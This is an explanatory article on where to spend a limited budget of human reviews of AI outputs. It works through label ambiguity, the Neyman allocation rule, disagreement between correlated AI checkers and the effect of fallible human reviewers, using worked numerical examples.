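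When people review a text on which models disagree, the most useful result may be a clearer rule, because it can settle many similar cases rather than just the one being labeled. For one of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with more precise definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a small random sample, then review texts on which the models disagree, and revise the rules until that no longer helps.

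When some texts remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of positives is between 30% and 40%.

The study doesn't show that every disputed text is ambiguous. Some may be difficult but have a right answer. The coders also had no training for the tasks, which could have increased their disagreement. The effect of the new instructions is good evidence of ambiguity in one of the 14 tasks.

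People often disagree in technical work too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings of code and of short texts describing code. For every criterion, the raters fell short of the study's highest level of agreement on more than a third of the items. Taking the median rating gives each item a single label, but an item may still have no single correct answer.

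Disputed items can also give a misleading picture of who judges best. In a study by He and colleagues, AI judges sometimes seemed to outperform people on the items where people disagreed most. The researchers then put a human rater in the AI judge's place and used the other people's ratings to choose the contested items. This rater seemed to have a similar advantage on some criteria. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look inconsistent, so anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

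The same problem arises with two models and yes-or-no questions. Exactly one model is right on each question where they disagree, so their accuracies on those questions add up to 100%. A third model could be right on 90% of those questions without being more accurate overall than the other two.

### Importance, uncertainty and cost

We can also use human labels to estimate averages, such as the error rates of several AI systems. The Neyman rule is a way to divide a budget among such tasks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) applies it to tasks where AI predictions are cheap and human answers are expensive.

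Let w be a task's importance, A its uncertainty, c the cost of one label and n the number of labels it receives. The task contributes wA/n to the total weighted error, so one more label reduces that error by about wA/n². Per dollar, the reduction is wA/(cn²). If this were larger for one task than for another, we could reduce the total by moving money to it. Under the best plan it is therefore the same for every task, which gives

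n proportional to √(wA/c).

A task gets twice as many labels if it is four times as important or four times as uncertain, and half as many if its labels cost four times as much.

The uncertainty A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. Formally, it is the smallest variance of Y − λF over all λ from 0 to 1, where Y is the human answer and F is the AI's prediction. A question that everyone answers the same way needs few labels even if the AI is useless, because A is small.

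Nobody knows A in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as the labels come in. Their method gives extra weight to tasks with few labels, in case an early estimate of A was too low by chance. In a simulation with 100 questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy.

On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where a language model predicted each person's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, splitting them equally among the questions was more accurate than the adaptive method, which sometimes underestimated a question's uncertainty and stopped sampling it too early. Even an allocation based on the true uncertainties would have reduced the error by only about a tenth, because the questions did not differ enough. The gains were larger when Ye and colleagues also varied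 the questions' importance and costs.

Part of the remaining uncertainty came from respondents' own inconsistency, which no model could fully predict. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, their answers matched their own earlier ones at 0.82 on average, while the AI's predictions matched respondents' answers at 0.76.

The Neyman rule spreads labels out because each additional label for the same average is worth less than the one before. But correcting an error in one output doesn't make correcting an error in another less valuable. The value of a review is then the probability that it corrects an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do and divided by the cost of the review. A reviewer should start with the outputs for which this value is highest.

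### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose two AI checkers each give a yes-or-no verdict on 10,000 outputs. The first is wrong on 10% of them and the second on 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on about 246 outputs, and they disagree on about 1,008. The first alone is wrong on about 754 of these, and the second alone on about 254.

The organization uses the second checker's verdicts, which contain 500 errors, and can have humans review 1,000 of them. We assume for now that the reviewers are always right. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an estimate of the original number of errors that weights each group by its size.

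| Plan | Disputed outputs reviewed | Agreed outputs reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed only | 1,000 | 0 | 252 | 248 | no estimate |
| Mostly disputed | 800 | 200 | 207 | 293 | ±200 |
| Half and half | 500 | 500 | 140 | 360 | ±130 |
| Neyman rule | 230 | 770 | 79 | 421 | ±110 |
| Random | about 101 | about 899 | 50 | 450 | ±130 |

Reviewing only disputed outputs corrects five times as many errors as random review. It also leaves all 246 shared errors in place.

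When the goal is to estimate the error rate, the Neyman rule assigns 77% of the reviews to agreed outputs. Agreed outputs are much less likely to be wrong than disputed ones, but there are nearly nine times as many, so they account for most of the uncertainty about the total number of errors. The improvement over random review is modest, reducing the margin from 130 errors to 110.

The half-and-half plan is better than random review here, since it has the same margin of error and corrects almost three times as many errors. An organization that mainly wants to correct outputs could choose the 800–200 plan, which makes 45 fewer corrections than reviewing only disputes but provides a rough check on shared errors. If similar batches arrive every week and the checkers don't change, four weeks of these checks add up to 800 agreed outputs.

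For training, 1,000 disputed outputs would supply about 748 mistakes by the first checker and 252 by the second. A random 1,000 would supply only about 100 and 50, but would include about 25 outputs that both checkers got wrong.

The number of outputs that a model flags for review does not measure how many contain errors. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a system that screened 56,198 web pages and sent 21,452 passages to a queue for human review. In a test on 300 pages that the system had given low priority, a model still flagged a possible problem on 100. The sample was deliberately weighted toward riskier pages, and no person checked the results, so we can't infer from either number how many pages contain errors.

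The order of review should also depend on how much harm an error would do. In the example, reviewing a disputed output has about a 25% chance of correcting an error, compared with 2.7% for an agreed one. If both reviews take the same effort, the agreed output should come first when an error in it would do more than about nine times as much harm as an error in the disputed one. For example, a medical dose on which both checkers agree may deserve review before a disputed spelling correction.

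### Correlated checkers and fallible reviewers

The correlation of 0.3 may be too low. Kota's models had correlations of at least 0.53, and Hossain and colleagues found an average of 0.56 among three leading models used as judges. With a correlation of 0.6, the two checkers in the example would share 442 errors and disagree on 615 outputs. Reviewing every dispute would correct only 58 of the second checker's errors. Using the other 385 reviews on random agreed outputs would correct about 18 more, bringing the total to 76, compared with 50 for random review.

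Reviewers' mistakes reduce the gains further. With a correlation of 0.3, the second checker is wrong on 252 of the 1,000 disputed outputs that people review. If the reviewers are wrong on 10% and their verdict always replaces the checker's, about 100 errors remain, so review removes about 152. If they are wrong on a quarter, review removes almost no errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the second checker is right on 91% of disputes, so reviewers who are wrong on 10% would make the results slightly worse.

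Outputs on which the checkers agree need even more care. Suppose the reviewers check 500 of them and are wrong 5% of the time. About 14 of these outputs contain shared errors. The reviewers would contradict the checkers on about 37 outputs, but the checkers would be right on 24 of those. Accepting every human verdict would increase the number of errors from about 14 to about 25, and the estimate of shared errors in the whole batch would be about 670 instead of 246.

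A second reviewer can fix most of this by checking only the 37 outputs on which the first reviewer contradicted both checkers. If the second reviewer is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first, both reviewers would report an error in about 14 cases, close to the true number. But if both reviewers share the misconception that misled the checkers, the second review won't help, and they will need different evidence or expertise.
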